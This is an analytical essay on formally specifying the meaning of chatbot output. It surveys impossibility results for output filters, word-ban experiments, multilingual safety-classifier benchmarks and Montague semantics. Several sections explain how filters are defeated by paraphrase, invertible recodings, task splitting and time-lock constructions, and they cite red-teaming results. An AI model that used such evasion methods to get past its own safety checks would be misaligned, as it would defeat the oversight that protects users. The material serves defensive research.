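# Can the meaning of AI-generated text be formally specified?

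## What it takes to state a property of text formally

A formal specification is a mathematical statement of which outputs or outcomes of a system are acceptable, precise enough to use in a proof. Engineers write specifications that require drones to stay inside a safe region or robots to avoid hitting anything, and can then try to prove that a particular design complies. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, produce text, and most of what people want to forbid them from producing depends on what the text means. Whether anyone can state such a property formally is a question for logic and linguistics as much as for computer science.

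Two representative properties are that an output contains no usable instructions for making a chemical or biological weapon and that it gives no harmful medical advice. Almost everyone understands both, but neither comes with a definition that a proof could use.

### Sets of permitted strings

A computer represents a text as a string, which is a finite sequence of symbols from some alphabet Σ. The set of all such strings is written Σ*. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) defines a specification of text as a subset *P* of Σ*, the permissible strings. A filter is a function that returns a string unchanged if it belongs to *P* and otherwise replaces it with a member of *P*, such as a refusal to answer. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) starts from the forbidden strings instead, which is equivalent because *P* contains all the other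 strings.

If every string either is acceptable or isn't, the acceptable strings form a set *P*, so in a weak sense a specification always exists, even if nobody can describe it. But a proof requires a description. A text of 1,000 characters over an alphabet of 100 symbols can take 10^2000 forms, so listing the members of *P* is impractical, and a usable specification has to identify them by a rule.

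A syntactic property depends only on the characters of a text. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of containing no ethnic slur from a supplied list. A semantic property depends on what the text means, so every paraphrase (a different string that conveys the same content in the same context) should share it. Their example is giving no instructions for illegal activities. The weapon property and the medical one are both semantic, so a rule for either must determine a text's content from its characters.

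A rule can be precise and still be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm always halts with the right answer about whether a text satisfies it. Amer and colleagues give the example of a policy that forbids every false sentence of arithmetic and no true one. The policy is formal, because logicians have an exact definition of truth for these sentences, but it follows from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem that no algorithm can sort the false sentences from the true. If the sentences may use addition but not multiplication, whether a sentence is false becomes decidable.

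A sound check never passes a text that violates the specification, though it may reject acceptable ones. A complete check, which Amer and colleagues call "permissive", never rejects an acceptable text. Either property is trivial to get alone, by blocking everything or passing everything. Amer and colleagues prove that if a model can output any string at all, a computable check can be both sound and complete exactly when the set of forbidden strings is decidable. If an algorithm decides the set, that algorithm is the check. Conversely, a check that is both sound and complete can be used to decide whether any string *w* is forbidden. One searches through prompts and random seeds until the model produces *w*, then runs the check on that prompt and *w*. For an undecidable set, every sound computable check must block infinitely many acceptable strings.

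Despite this theorem, a perfect check exists in principle for real chatbots, because they stop at some maximum length. That leaves finitely many possible outputs, and every finite set is decidable. But if the policy is undecidable, no algorithm can produce that check from the length limit. The theorem also doesn't set a minimum error rate for ordinary use. More importantly, Amer and colleagues take the forbidden set as given and treat how to specify it as a separate matter, although specifying it is most of the difficulty for a category like "harmful medical advice".

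Systems engineers distinguish between specification, verification and validation. In the glossary of *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, specification means defining the desired behaviour, verification means justifying the claim that a system meets that definition, and validation means checking whether the definition captures what people need.

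Verification may well get easier. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023) describes how a human could write a specification and a powerful AI could supply a tool with a proof that the tool meets it. Nobody has to understand the proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, takes about 350 lines of Python. As a toy demonstration, Tegmark and a colleague trained a neural network to add binary numbers, automatically extracted ordinary code from it, and proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. This works because everybody already knows what "adds correctly" means and can specify it in one line. Even a perfect proof checker would not provide an equivalent specification for medical advice.

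### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds a general framework around this kind of proof. In this framework, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with three further components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what the modellers are unsure of. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

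In their formal version, a policy π maps each history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model *m* maps a state and an action to a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Using a set allows the model to leave unknown probabilities unspecified. The specification assigns every pair (π, *m*) a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, which must fall within a permissible range. The guarantee can be a proof of perfect compliance or a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation.

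Without the world model, this framework reduces to a set *P* of permitted strings. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a verifier with no world model can only check relations between inputs and outputs, whereas people often care about outcomes. "Contains no weapon synthesis route" at least looks like a property of the output, but whether the output is "harmful" depends on what would happen to a patient.

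They rank ways of obtaining a specification on a scale from 0 to 7:

| Level | What serves as the specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | The intuitions and preferences of a pool of human judges |
| 2 | A text in natural language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal statements of limited properties that are relatively tractable to express |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural components standing for learned human concepts |
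| 5 | Statements composed of parts that AI synthesises and humans audit |
| 6 | Hand-written formal statements of comprehensive properties, at substantial effort |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts |

The order reflects how much safety each approach would give if it succeeded, which is no guide to whether it can.

Many chatbot filters work at Level 2, using one language model to judge the output of another. The English words "gives no harmful medical advice" serve as the specification, but the set *P* that the filter enforces is whatever the judging model accepts. That set is mathematically well defined, because the judging model is a function, and someone could even prove a theorem about it. The theorem would establish that outputs satisfy the judge, but concluding that they are harmless would require trusting the judge. *In response to critiques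 of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025), a defence by one of the framework's co-authors, similarly complains that in Constitutional AI, which guides a model with written principles, it is not entirely clear what the principles amount to in the model's behaviour.

Level 4 tries to state the rule in logic and use learning only for single concepts. For the medical property, a first attempt might read: for every output *y*, treatment *t* and patient *q*, if *y* recommends *t* to *q*, then *t* is not harmful to *q*. "Recommends" and "harmful to" would be trained classifiers, and the rest would be ordinary logic that a human can inspect and a prover can reason with. This improves on level 2 because people can debate the structure of the rule separately from the quality of the classifiers. But any theorem holds only for the learned predicates. If an output recommends a dangerous treatment in wording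 that the "recommends" classifier misses, the "if" clause is evaluated as false and the rule counts as satisfied.

### The chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice

Dalrymple and colleagues say that writing specifications is routine for automated controllers and many domain-specific systems, but gets harder as systems operate in open-ended settings without well-defined scope. Their example, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, is almost the same as the medical one.

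A robust formalisation of harm would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out to be harmful may depend on many kinds of facts in complicated ways. In one sketch of a medical diagnosis agent, the world model has to cover human physiology and pathology as well as environmental factors in disease, but the specification is still an English sentence about precise diagnoses and effective treatments.

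A specification could avoid the world model by forbidding only advice that the chatbot itself "believes" to be harmful. Checking this would require reliably extracting the system's beliefs, which is difficult for a black box. Song and colleagues report that researchers can sometimes determine what a system assesses to be true, but in other cases have no insight into what, if anything, it assesses to be true, and honesty then has no operational definition. Even if beliefs could be read perfectly, the specification would still permit harmful advice from a chatbot that is sincerely mistaken about a drug interaction.

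"Harm" is also a vague predicate, with edge cases where people disagree about whether anyone was harmed. Dalrymple and colleagues define it in an appendix, building on earlier work on causal models. Their definition assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and sets a default utility for the situation, meaning what one would normally expect. An event causes harm if the actual outcome is worse than the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a chatbot recommends drug A and the patient ends up with kidney damage, which has a utility of 0.3. If the default is 0.8 and drug B would have brought recovery at 0.9, the advice was harmful. If the default is 0.2, as it might be for a patient who was already dying, the same advice with the same result was not harmful. The definition is exact, but someone must still supply the default, the utilities and the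 causal model, so disagreements about edge cases become disagreements about those inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and concede that applying it in a complex world model would be a challenge.

One response to the difficulty of defining harm is to use a proxy, which can often be found: something that correlates with harm and is easier to define and measure. For medical advice, the proxy might be agreement with published guidelines. Proxies tend to fail once a system optimises for them, an effect known as Goodhart's law, because the correlation holds for ordinary texts but breaks for the unusual ones that optimisation produces. The paper concludes that a specification may need to be highly accurate to remain reliable, especially under strong optimisation. Learning the specification from human data has a related limit, since most sources of data don't determine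 a unique answer even in unlimited quantity.

Conservative predicates look more promising for text. Such a predicate is sufficient for safety but not necessary, so a check for it is sound but incomplete, meaning that any text that passes is safe but some safe text may be rejected. Glukhov and colleagues describe the extreme version for language models, a fixed list of pre-approved outputs, and note that it restricts the model's usefulness. The proposal for DNA synthesisers that provably refuse certain pathogens relies on the same idea. It is unclear how much a conservative predicate for open conversation would have to reject, and its value probably depends on that.

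The framework also allows several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them. Requiring an output to satisfy all of them closes only the gaps that they do not all share. If each specification was built by matching surface features of text, a new paraphrase might well evade them all.

Ammann does not think these replies make guaranteed safe AI a promising approach to building safe chatbots. She writes that natural language is so open a domain that specifying safety formally "seems intractable", and recommends the approach for electrical grids, supply chains and verified software instead. A critic in the comments on her post, who attended the workshop where the framework was drafted, is frustrated that advocates discuss only well-understood closed domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but invoke current and near-future AI in general when they argue that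 it is needed. Ammann and the critic both exclude natural language, but neither proves that it has to be excluded. The term "open domain" also covers several difficulties that have different causes and perhaps different remedies.

### Four obstacles

The most obvious difficulty is that many different strings can have the same content. A text that describes a synthesis route still describes it after being translated, reordered, or retold as a conversation between two characters. The set of permitted texts can still have a sharp boundary, but we lack a finite rule that puts all these versions on the same side of it.

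Texts also convey things they do not state. If someone asks whether it is safe to drink alcohol while taking a new medicine, the reply "My uncle did for years and never had a problem" suggests that it is safe without saying so, and what it does say may be true. Linguists call this kind of suggestion an implicature, a meaning the hearer works out from the speaker's words and the situation. A specification that covered only what sentences literally assert would allow the reply.

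Dependence on context is a separate problem that affects even fully explicit text. "Take two tablets every four hours" may be sound advice for an adult and dangerous for a toddler, so no set of strings alone can classify it correctly. One can instead specify a set of pairs, each with a context and a string, but then one must formally define what a context includes, which can be a lot. Song and colleagues mention biology laboratory protocols that serve both benign and harmful experiments, and harmful tasks that people can split into parts that are each harmless alone. When a task is split this way, the relevant context may be spread over other conversations.

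Vague boundaries would remain after all of that. People who know every fact about a case may still disagree about whether the advice was harmful. Philosophers dispute how logic should treat vague words. Many different sets *P* fit the word "harmful" about equally well, so whoever writes the specification has to choose one. The weapon property is somewhat vague too, because it is unclear how many steps can be missing before a route stops being a route, but I expect paraphrase to be its larger problem.

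None of the four depends on how readers react. Whether a person believes a text, ignores it or acts on it affects the damage it does, and Amer and colleagues treat that case separately by modelling a recipient as a function from messages to actions. But a chemist can tell whether a page contains a synthesis route without knowing who will read it. Similarly, "harmful advice" can mean advice that would injure the patient if followed, which is a medical question whether or not anyone follows it. A realistic model of a reader would also have to include how the reader gets from the string to its content, so the problem of specifying that content comes before the problem of modelling a reaction.

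## Forbidden words and the limits of matching strings

The simplest way to specify which strings are permitted is to list words they may not contain. A program can check this rule with certainty, and anyone can read it. But the listed words only stand in for a subject, and a writer can often convey the subject without them. In the party game Taboo, for example, one player tries to get the others to guess a target word without using five related words printed on a card.

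### Taboo with banned stems

In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had language models play the game in Italian. They transcribed 194 cards from a physical edition and asked two freely downloadable models to describe each target in at most 30 words. The models were Google's small Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which they ran both with and without letting it write out its reasoning before answering.

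A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a score *s* for every token, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(*s*). Setting a token's score to −∞ makes its probability zero, so the model cannot produce it.

Candussio and colleagues used this in two ways. For the fixed ban, a program reduces each forbidden word to its stem, the part that its inflected forms share, before the model writes anything. It then bans every token that starts with a forbidden stem and every token that is itself the start of one. The second rule covers words that the vocabulary splits partway through the stem. Together, the two rules ban the first piece of every forbidden word, so the model can never begin one. They also block any harmless word that the model would begin with the same piece.

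The dynamic ban acts only after the model completes a word. A program then compares the word's stem with the forbidden stems. If one matches, the program deletes the word, blocks its first token at that position only, and lets the model continue from there.

For comparison, the researchers also ran the models with no list, with the list given as an instruction in the prompt, and, for Gemma only, with a method that steers the model's internal activations away from the forbidden concepts. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that avoided the forbidden words, words with the same roots, and the target word.

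| Condition | Gemma 3 | gpt-oss, no reasoning | gpt-oss, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 34.0 | 24.7 | 34.0 |
| List in the prompt | 91.2 | 72.2 | 97.4 |
| Fixed ban | 98.5 | 82.5 | 92.3 |
| Dynamic ban | 96.4 | 82.0 | 87.1 |
| Steering | 55.7 | not run | not run |

With Gemma, both bans blocked every forbidden word and derived form. The remaining failures were descriptions that contained the target word. The bans didn't prevent these because the cards list the five related words but not the target, and nobody had told the models to avoid it. Without reasoning, gpt-oss used the target word on 17.5% of cards under either ban.

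The fixed ban also blocked a lot of harmless text. The card for *accipicchia*, an exclamation of surprise, forbids the phrase *per la miseria*, roughly "what a misery". The program treated *per* ("for") and *la* ("the") as forbidden stems and removed 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and articles and unrelated words such as *larghezza* ("width"). On average, the ban removed 469 of the vocabulary's 262,145 tokens per card, a tiny share that can still include words that are hard to write a sentence without. The dynamic ban avoids this error because it checks complete words, but it still matches them by stem, regardless of their role in the sentence.

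The opposite error is to let forbidden content through. Eight people read descriptions of 80 targets and tried to name them. They succeeded with 38.1% of the descriptions written under a ban, 31.0% of those written under steering and 23.4% of those written with the list of forbidden words in the prompt. If the ban were meant to keep the concept from getting across, each correct guess would be a failure. The order of the three methods is uncertain. The gap between the ban and the prompt could be chance, since the percentages fit counts of 24 out of 63 and 15 out of 64, and leaked target words may have helped some guessers.

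Many of the wrong guesses had little to do with the ban. The researchers flagged 25 of 160 descriptions as inappropriate, including one that described semolina as a small, often salty drop of liquid. Under the same rule, annotators who had time to write their own descriptions did far better. 97.5% of their descriptions complied, and other annotators guessed 85% of the targets.

No human guessed from descriptions written without a list of forbidden words, so how much the ban hinders human readers is unknown. An automatic test gives Gemma a description and checks whether the target's first token is among Gemma's ten most probable next tokens. For Gemma's own descriptions, it was 24.7% of the time with no list, 17.5% under the fixed ban and 17.0% under the dynamic one, so each ban lowered the success rate by about three tenths.

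An everyday noun is easier to paraphrase than a technical procedure, so none of these rates applies to weapon synthesis routes, but both kinds of error still occur. Suppose a medical chatbot's filter has the drug name "warfarin" on its list. It would block "Do not take aspirin with warfarin unless your doctor says so" and pass "Aspirin is fine with your blood thinner", which could lead to serious bleeding. Adding "blood thinner" to the list would block the second sentence, but also every leaflet that uses the phrase to warn against the combination.

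### The recoding theorem

A longer or cleverer list would presumably do better than five stems. Glukhov and colleagues prove that, under one strong requirement, no rule about output strings can work at all if it is meant to target content.

Let *S* be the finite set of strings up to some fixed length. A recoding is a function *g* from *S* to *S* that never sends two strings to the same one, and so can be undone. The invariance of semantic censorship is the requirement that if a string *x* is impermissible, then *g*(*x*) is also impermissible for any recipient who can undo *g*, because that recipient ends up with the same content. This extends the idea that paraphrases of a forbidden text should be forbidden too.

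They also assume that the model can apply any recoding to its own output when instructed to. The theorem then concerns a recipient who may be able to undo an arbitrary recoding that the checker doesn't know. In that case, the set *P* of permitted strings is either empty or all of *S*.

The proof is short. Suppose *P* is neither. Then some string *a* is permitted and some string *b* is not. Let *g* be the recoding that exchanges *a* and *b* and leaves every other string alone. By the assumption, the model could have produced *a* by applying *g* to *b*. The recipient may know how to undo *g*, so by the invariance requirement *a* is impermissible. But *a* was permitted, which is a contradiction. (Glukhov and colleagues exchange two sets of equal size instead of two single strings, but one of each is enough.)

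Suppose *S* contains four strings, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and only 11 has forbidden content on its ordinary reading. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 recodings of this set. One of them exchanges 11 and 10, so a recipient who can undo it gets the forbidden content from 10, and 10 cannot be in *P*. Another exchanges 11 and 01, and a third exchanges 11 and 00, so those strings are ruled out too and *P* is empty. If none of the four strings had forbidden content on its ordinary reading, no recoding could give any of them forbidden content, and *P* would contain all four.

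Now suppose the checker knows that the recipient can undo just one recoding, which exchanges 11 with 10 and 00 with 01. Invariance then forbids 11 and 10. The strings 00 and 01 only turn into each other, so *P* contains both. The strings and the requirement are the same as before, but *P* was empty in the first version because the checker didn't know the recipient and took all 24 recodings equally seriously. The theorem therefore leaves open whether one can specify forbidden content for a known reader. It shows that a set of strings alone can't specify it when any string might mean anything to somebody.

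### Where the key already holds the content

To undo a recoding, the recipient needs a key that describes how to get from *g*(*x*) back to *x*. The exchange used in the proof has a short key if the two strings are short, but that key contains the forbidden string. Someone whose key says to read "good morning" as a particular synthesis route already has the route, so a chatbot that outputs "good morning" gives them no new information about it.

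Recodings that don't single out one text can be worse, because the key may hold far more information than the message, including every forbidden text. There are 10^2000 possible texts of 1,000 characters over 100 symbols, and each takes about 6,600 bits to write down. Counting the possible recodings of that set shows that almost all of them need a key of more than 10^2003 bits, which nobody could store.

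The requirement is reasonable for the remaining keys, which are short and do not depend on the content. For example, anyone who reads Turkish can reverse a translation into Turkish with the same knowledge, whatever the text is about. Hardly anyone would accept a rule that forbids a synthesis route in English but allows it in Turkish.

But the proof fails if only short keys are allowed. There are at most 2^*k* keys of *k* bits, so each forbidden text has at most 2^*k* recoded versions. For *k* = 20, that is about a million versions per text, in a set of 10^2000 strings. If forbidden texts make up a small enough share of all strings to begin with, some strings stay permitted. Whether those strings include much useful prose, and whether a program could recognise every recoded version in a reasonable time, depends on the keys.

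Glukhov and colleagues concede part of this. They write that in practice a user can't be expected to know which outputs are permitted, and so would have to rely on a recoding chosen without that knowledge. They add that language models make mistakes when they compute, so the assumption that models follow instructions may also fail, although access to tools can fix that. Their separate argument from the undecidability of program behaviour concerns code, so it doesn't resolve these problems for prose.

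### Approving answers in advance

Glukhov and colleagues get around this by no longer trying to restrict content. A syntactic rule doesn't guarantee anything about recoded text, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Word lists are one such rule, but an unreliable one. Glukhov and colleagues instead restrict outputs to a fairly small set of templates that people have approved beforehand.

A template is a sequence of ordinary tokens and variables. An email assistant might use "[Sender] requests a meeting on [Date] at [Time] for [Topic]". The model, or a separate classifier, picks the template that fits best, and the system stores the content of the variables separately. Designers could find suitable templates by grouping users' requests to earlier systems. The set is small enough for people to vet every template. A recoded version of forbidden text would have to match an approved template by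 accident, which is extremely unlikely with so few templates.

This gives a specification that a proof could use, because *P* is a list, membership is decidable, and a check can be both sound and complete. But humans still have to judge meaning informally, once per template, before deployment, and they judge only the fixed words. "Take [dose] of [drug] every [interval]" is a good template, but whether it gives harmful advice depends entirely on what fills the blanks.

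Allowing only approved templates rules out nearly everything that people use chatbots for. With 1,000 complete approved answers, each reply can carry only about 10 bits of information, enough to pick one answer out of the thousand. Many harmless texts are forbidden because nobody wrote them down in advance. Glukhov and colleagues point out that if the inputs must match templates too and the model answers deterministically, a lookup table can replace the model, and they accept that the table would be far less useful than existing models. The guarantee also covers each output only on its own. These limits may be acceptable for a system that reads out drug leaflets, or for one program passing requests to another.

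### A harm that no filter can compute in time

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) also reach a negative result about output filters. Their argument depends on limits to the checker's computing time, whereas the recoding theorem depends on the recipient having information that the checker lacks. A perfect check exists in principle for length-limited chatbots, but it is useless if it takes too long to run.

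They represent harm by a function H, which assigns every output a non-negative number, with zero meaning benign. One can think of H as measuring the harm the text actually leads to. Neither the model nor the filter can query H while the system runs, though both may have been trained on examples of harmful and harmless outputs. The filter receives the prompt and the answer. It may run for longer than the model, but only for polynomial time, the usual mathematical stand-in for feasible computation.

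The theorem depends on a cryptographic assumption that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create, but solving it takes a set number of steps that must be done in order, so extra computers don't help. In the original design, by Rivest and colleagues in 1996, the solver must find the remainder when *r* raised to the power 2^*t* is divided by *n*, where *n* is the product of two secret primes. Suppose *n* = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. A solver squares 2 ten times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time, and gets 16. The puzzle's creator can skip most of this work by knowing that 77 = 7 × 11, which means that adding 6 × 10 = 60 to the exponent doesn't change the remainder. The exponent 2^10 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. The assumption is that when the primes have hundreds of digits and *t* is enormous,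 no comparable shortcut exists for anyone who doesn't know the primes. Quantum computers would break this design, but cryptographers have recently built other time-lock puzzles on a problem that may be hard even for quantum computers.

The result is that for every language model M, there is another model M′, about as fast, and a harm function H′ that rates the outputs of M′ as harmful. If time-lock puzzles exist, no efficient filter can tell the outputs of M′ from those of M.

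The result depends heavily on H′, a notion of harm constructed for the proof. H′ makes the harm of a text depend on the solution to a time-lock puzzle whose difficulty grows exponentially with the running time of M. It is a legitimate mathematical function whether or not anyone can compute it. But the theorem establishes only that some notion of harm defeats every efficient filter, not that "gives instructions for a chemical weapon" or any other category a developer has written down does so.

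Ball and colleagues write that output filters are "trivial to construct" if it is easy to determine whether an output is harmful, and that filtering becomes an interesting question only where harm is hard to assess. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of clients with certain characteristics. They also infer that in some situations the only way to judge how harmful an action is may be to carry it out.

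The two running examples fall on different sides of that line. Synthesis instructions have to be usable by somebody. If a reader with ordinary means and no secret knowledge can get a synthesis route out of a text, a filter with the same means can too, at least in principle, so nothing corresponds to the puzzle in H′. Harmful medical advice is less clear. A filter can easily catch a chatbot that recommends ten times the normal dose. But for an unusual combination of treatments in an unusual patient, the harm may depend on how events unfold, which no filter can work out from the text, and there the theorem is at least a reason for caution. For harms that are easy to judge, the paper's broader conclusion that no filter outside the model can make an AI system safe goes further than this theorem does.

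### Classifiers that need not be perfect

Developers can reply that a filter only has to be right nearly always on the texts that do occur, not on every string in *S*, most of which are gibberish that no chatbot will ever produce. Modern filters are classifiers, neural networks trained on large numbers of texts labelled acceptable or unacceptable. They compute a score for each new text and block it above some threshold, rather than matching words. Because such a network has been trained on a great deal of language, it tends to give paraphrases similar scores even when they share no words. In that sense its scores depend on meaning, though nobody has written down the rule that relates the two.

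Some of the evidence that this can work well comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It trains classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of English rules about what is allowed. The rules permit help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2026, the first version raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The new version refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts to defeat it, testers found one high-risk vulnerability.

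The developer reported these figures about its own product, and the second kind is hard to interpret as an error rate because it depends on who was trying and how. Still, a filter that bothers one harmless user in 2,000 is far from either permitting nothing or permitting everything.

Two features also put the system outside the recoding theorem. Its main classifier judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the peer-reviewed account, contrasts this with earlier systems that examined outputs in isolation. A first stage, which uses less computation, reads the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while writing. Glukhov and colleagues say that their strict impossibility result does not cover checks that examine the input as well as the output, and that they left aside methods based on internal representations.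 *NeuroFilter* (2026), written from the defender's side, makes the same point. When a prompt asked for an answer under an invertible recoding, its activation-based detectors stayed accurate in all but the earliest layers of the model, though with slightly less confidence than usual. Glukhov and colleagues counter that it could be hard to guarantee that such a detector works consistently. A low error rate over one month of traffic does not provide that guarantee, because a proof would have to cover all inputs.

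Translation offers a more public test. A classifier that tracks content should treat a text and its translation alike, so its accuracy across languages roughly indicates how far it meets the reasonable part of the invariance requirement. Researchers usually report recall, the share of violating texts that the classifier catches, and the false-positive rate, the share of acceptable texts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are violations, and F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. If precision and recall are both 0.9, F1 is also 0.9, and the classifier misses one violation in ten and is wrong about one flag in ten.

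On PolyGuardPrompts, a set of 29,000 items in 17 languages translated from English safety data, the better classifiers score at about that level on users' queries. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.91 for its own classifier and 0.89 for the one released with the benchmark. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports 0.86 for a model with only 0.8 billion parameters. For chatbots' answers, the best F1 that Zhao and colleagues found was 0.75. These averages don't show whether the same text gets the same verdict in all 17 languages, as invariance would require. *SingGuard* (2026) observes that models often flag too few unsafe queries in languages other than English. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes such failures to training that never exercised the classifier's boundary between safe and unsafe text in those languages, so a good English score is no evidence of good performance in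 them.

Zhao and colleagues also built a harder test. They extracted rules from 17 regulatory documents and generated queries and answers directly in each of 13 language settings, without translation. Eleven existing classifiers and two of their own then judged whether the texts were safe. Results for three of them, all as percentages:

| Classifier | Plain queries: violations caught | Plain queries: acceptable texts flagged | Answers: violations caught | Answers: acceptable texts flagged |
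|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67 | 22 | 24 | 17 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 94 | 27 | 44 | 0 |
| BabelGuard-7B (their own) | 99 | 6 | 49 | 0 |

Even the best classifier missed half of the violating answers, and eight of the eleven existing ones caught fewer than 10%. The comparison is harsher than real use because the researchers deliberately wrote borderline answers and supplied the relevant rule only to gpt-oss-safeguard and BabelGuard, the two classifiers in the table that can take one as input. The others applied whatever general notion of safety they had learned. The correct labels came from agreement among five language models, and individual human annotators gave the same labels to only 72.6% of the answers. BabelGuard's F1 on answers varied little by language, from 0.62 in German to 0.68 in French and Spanish, but it had trained on all 13 settings, all of them in major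 languages.

The two error rates, one mistaken refusal in 2,000 and a quarter of acceptable queries flagged, differ mostly because the texts differ. Almost all questions in ordinary traffic are far from any forbidden subject, while the benchmark's acceptable queries are minimal edits of forbidden ones. "Need not be perfect" is therefore a claim about a particular mixture of texts, and a filter that meets it on one mixture may fail on another.

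A classifier's accuracy also depends on the rule it is meant to enforce, and that rule can change. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. In biology, it had chosen to block almost everything. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then spent several weeks rewriting the English rules to exempt benign uses, with feedback from internal and external experts. After it retrained the classifier, about 85% fewer biology queries were diverted to a weaker model. The company deliberately continued to block some content that was very probably harmless, and it considers some false positives inevitable. This resembles a conservative predicate, except that nobody has proved that the classifier blocks everything dangerous.

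A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that new cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives. Part of the improvement came from a policy change. The company now allows users to find software vulnerabilities with the model, but not to develop exploits for them.

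## Montague's logic for English and how much real text it covers

A classifier may treat most paraphrases alike, but nobody has stated the rule it follows, so there is nothing to write a proof about. Formal semantics, a field between logic and linguistics, tries to state such rules. It uses a sentence's words and grammar to derive its truth conditions, the circumstances in which the sentence is true.

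Leading logicians and philosophers once thought this impossible for ordinary language. Alfred Tarski, who defined truth exactly for formal languages in the 1930s, doubted that anyone could do the same for English or Polish. Speakers can use such a language to talk about the truth of sentences in that same language, which leads to paradoxes such as "This sentence is false", and nobody had specified exactly which strings count as sentences. Peter Strawson, who belonged to a rival school that studied everyday usage, ended a 1950 essay by claiming that ordinary language has no exact logic.

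Richard Montague, a student of Tarski's, was at first just as sceptical. *Richard Montague's Turn Towards Natural Language* (2026) quotes a 1964 textbook in which he and a co-author called the systematic study of the logic of English "either extremely laborious or impossible". He changed his mind after teaching a seminar on language in Amsterdam in 1966. In a 1970 paper, he wrote that there is "no important theoretical difference between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians".

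Montague supported this claim by writing complete rules of grammar and meaning for small parts of English, called fragments. This doesn't fully answer Tarski, because a fragment without the word "true" avoids the paradox only by leaving out the sentences that cause it. But a specification of what a text says about drugs may not need those sentences.

### From a sentence to a formula

Montague applied model-theoretic semantics, the standard way to give meaning to logical languages, to English. A model consists of some individuals and an interpretation, which assigns an individual to each name and a set of individuals to each noun or simple verb. In a model with three individuals, Ann, Bob and Carl, "patient" might denote the set {Ann, Bob} and "sleeps" the set {Ann, Bob, Carl}.

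Sentence A entails sentence B if B is true in every model where A is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) gives the example that "John walks and sings" entails "John walks". "Walks and sings" denotes the set of individuals who both walk and sing, so in any model where John is in that set, he is also in the set of walkers.

For this to work for unlimited numbers of sentences, the meaning of a phrase must depend only on the meanings of its parts and how the grammar combines them. This is the principle of compositionality. Every grammar rule therefore comes with a rule for combining meanings. Adapting the encyclopedia's example, one can derive the logical form of "Every patient sleeps" as follows:

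1. "Patient" and "sleeps" contribute the predicates patient and sleeps.
2. "Every" contributes λPλQ∀x[P(x) → Q(x)]. The symbol ∀x means "for every x", the arrow means "if … then", and λP marks a slot that the next property will fill.
3. The grammar joins "every" to "patient". The matching meaning rule puts patient into the slot P, which gives λQ∀x[patient(x) → Q(x)]. This function returns "true" for exactly those properties that all patients have.
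4. The grammar joins "every patient" to "sleeps", and sleeps fills the slot Q. The result is ∀x[patient(x) → sleeps(x)].

The formula is true in the model above because Ann and Bob both sleep. A program can carry out these steps without any information about patients or sleep, and the same steps work for "Every drug dissolves".

Some sentences have more than one derivation. "Every patient takes a drug" can mean either of these, where ∃y means "there is a y" and ∧ means "and":

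- ∀x[patient(x) → ∃y[drug(y) ∧ takes(x, y)]]: each patient takes some drug, possibly a different one.
- ∃y[drug(y) ∧ ∀x[patient(x) → takes(x, y)]]: there is one drug that all the patients take.

If Ann takes only aspirin and Bob takes only warfarin, the first formula is true and the second is false. For the first reading, Montague's grammar joins "every patient" to "takes a drug". For the second, it builds "every patient takes him₁", where "him₁" is a placeholder, and then replaces the placeholder with "a drug". A checker must either choose one formula or test both. The safer option is to test both and block the text if either violates the specification.

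Sentences with the same grammar can also differ in what they entail. "John finds a unicorn" entails that there is a unicorn, but "John seeks a unicorn" has a reading that doesn't. Montague treated the object of "seek" as something more abstract than an individual, so the formula for that reading doesn't entail that a unicorn exists. "Believe that" and "say that" block similar inferences, since a report of what someone believes or said can be true even if the belief or statement is false.

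### Pronouns that cross a full stop

Instructions and advice usually take more than one sentence, but Montague considered sentences only in isolation. For example, in the text "A patient takes warfarin. She bruises easily.", the first sentence becomes ∃x[patient(x) ∧ takes(x, warfarin)]. The second would have to become bruises(x), but the quantifier ∃x applies only inside the first formula, so nothing determines who this x is. The formula ∃x[bruises(x)] would mean only that somebody bruises easily.

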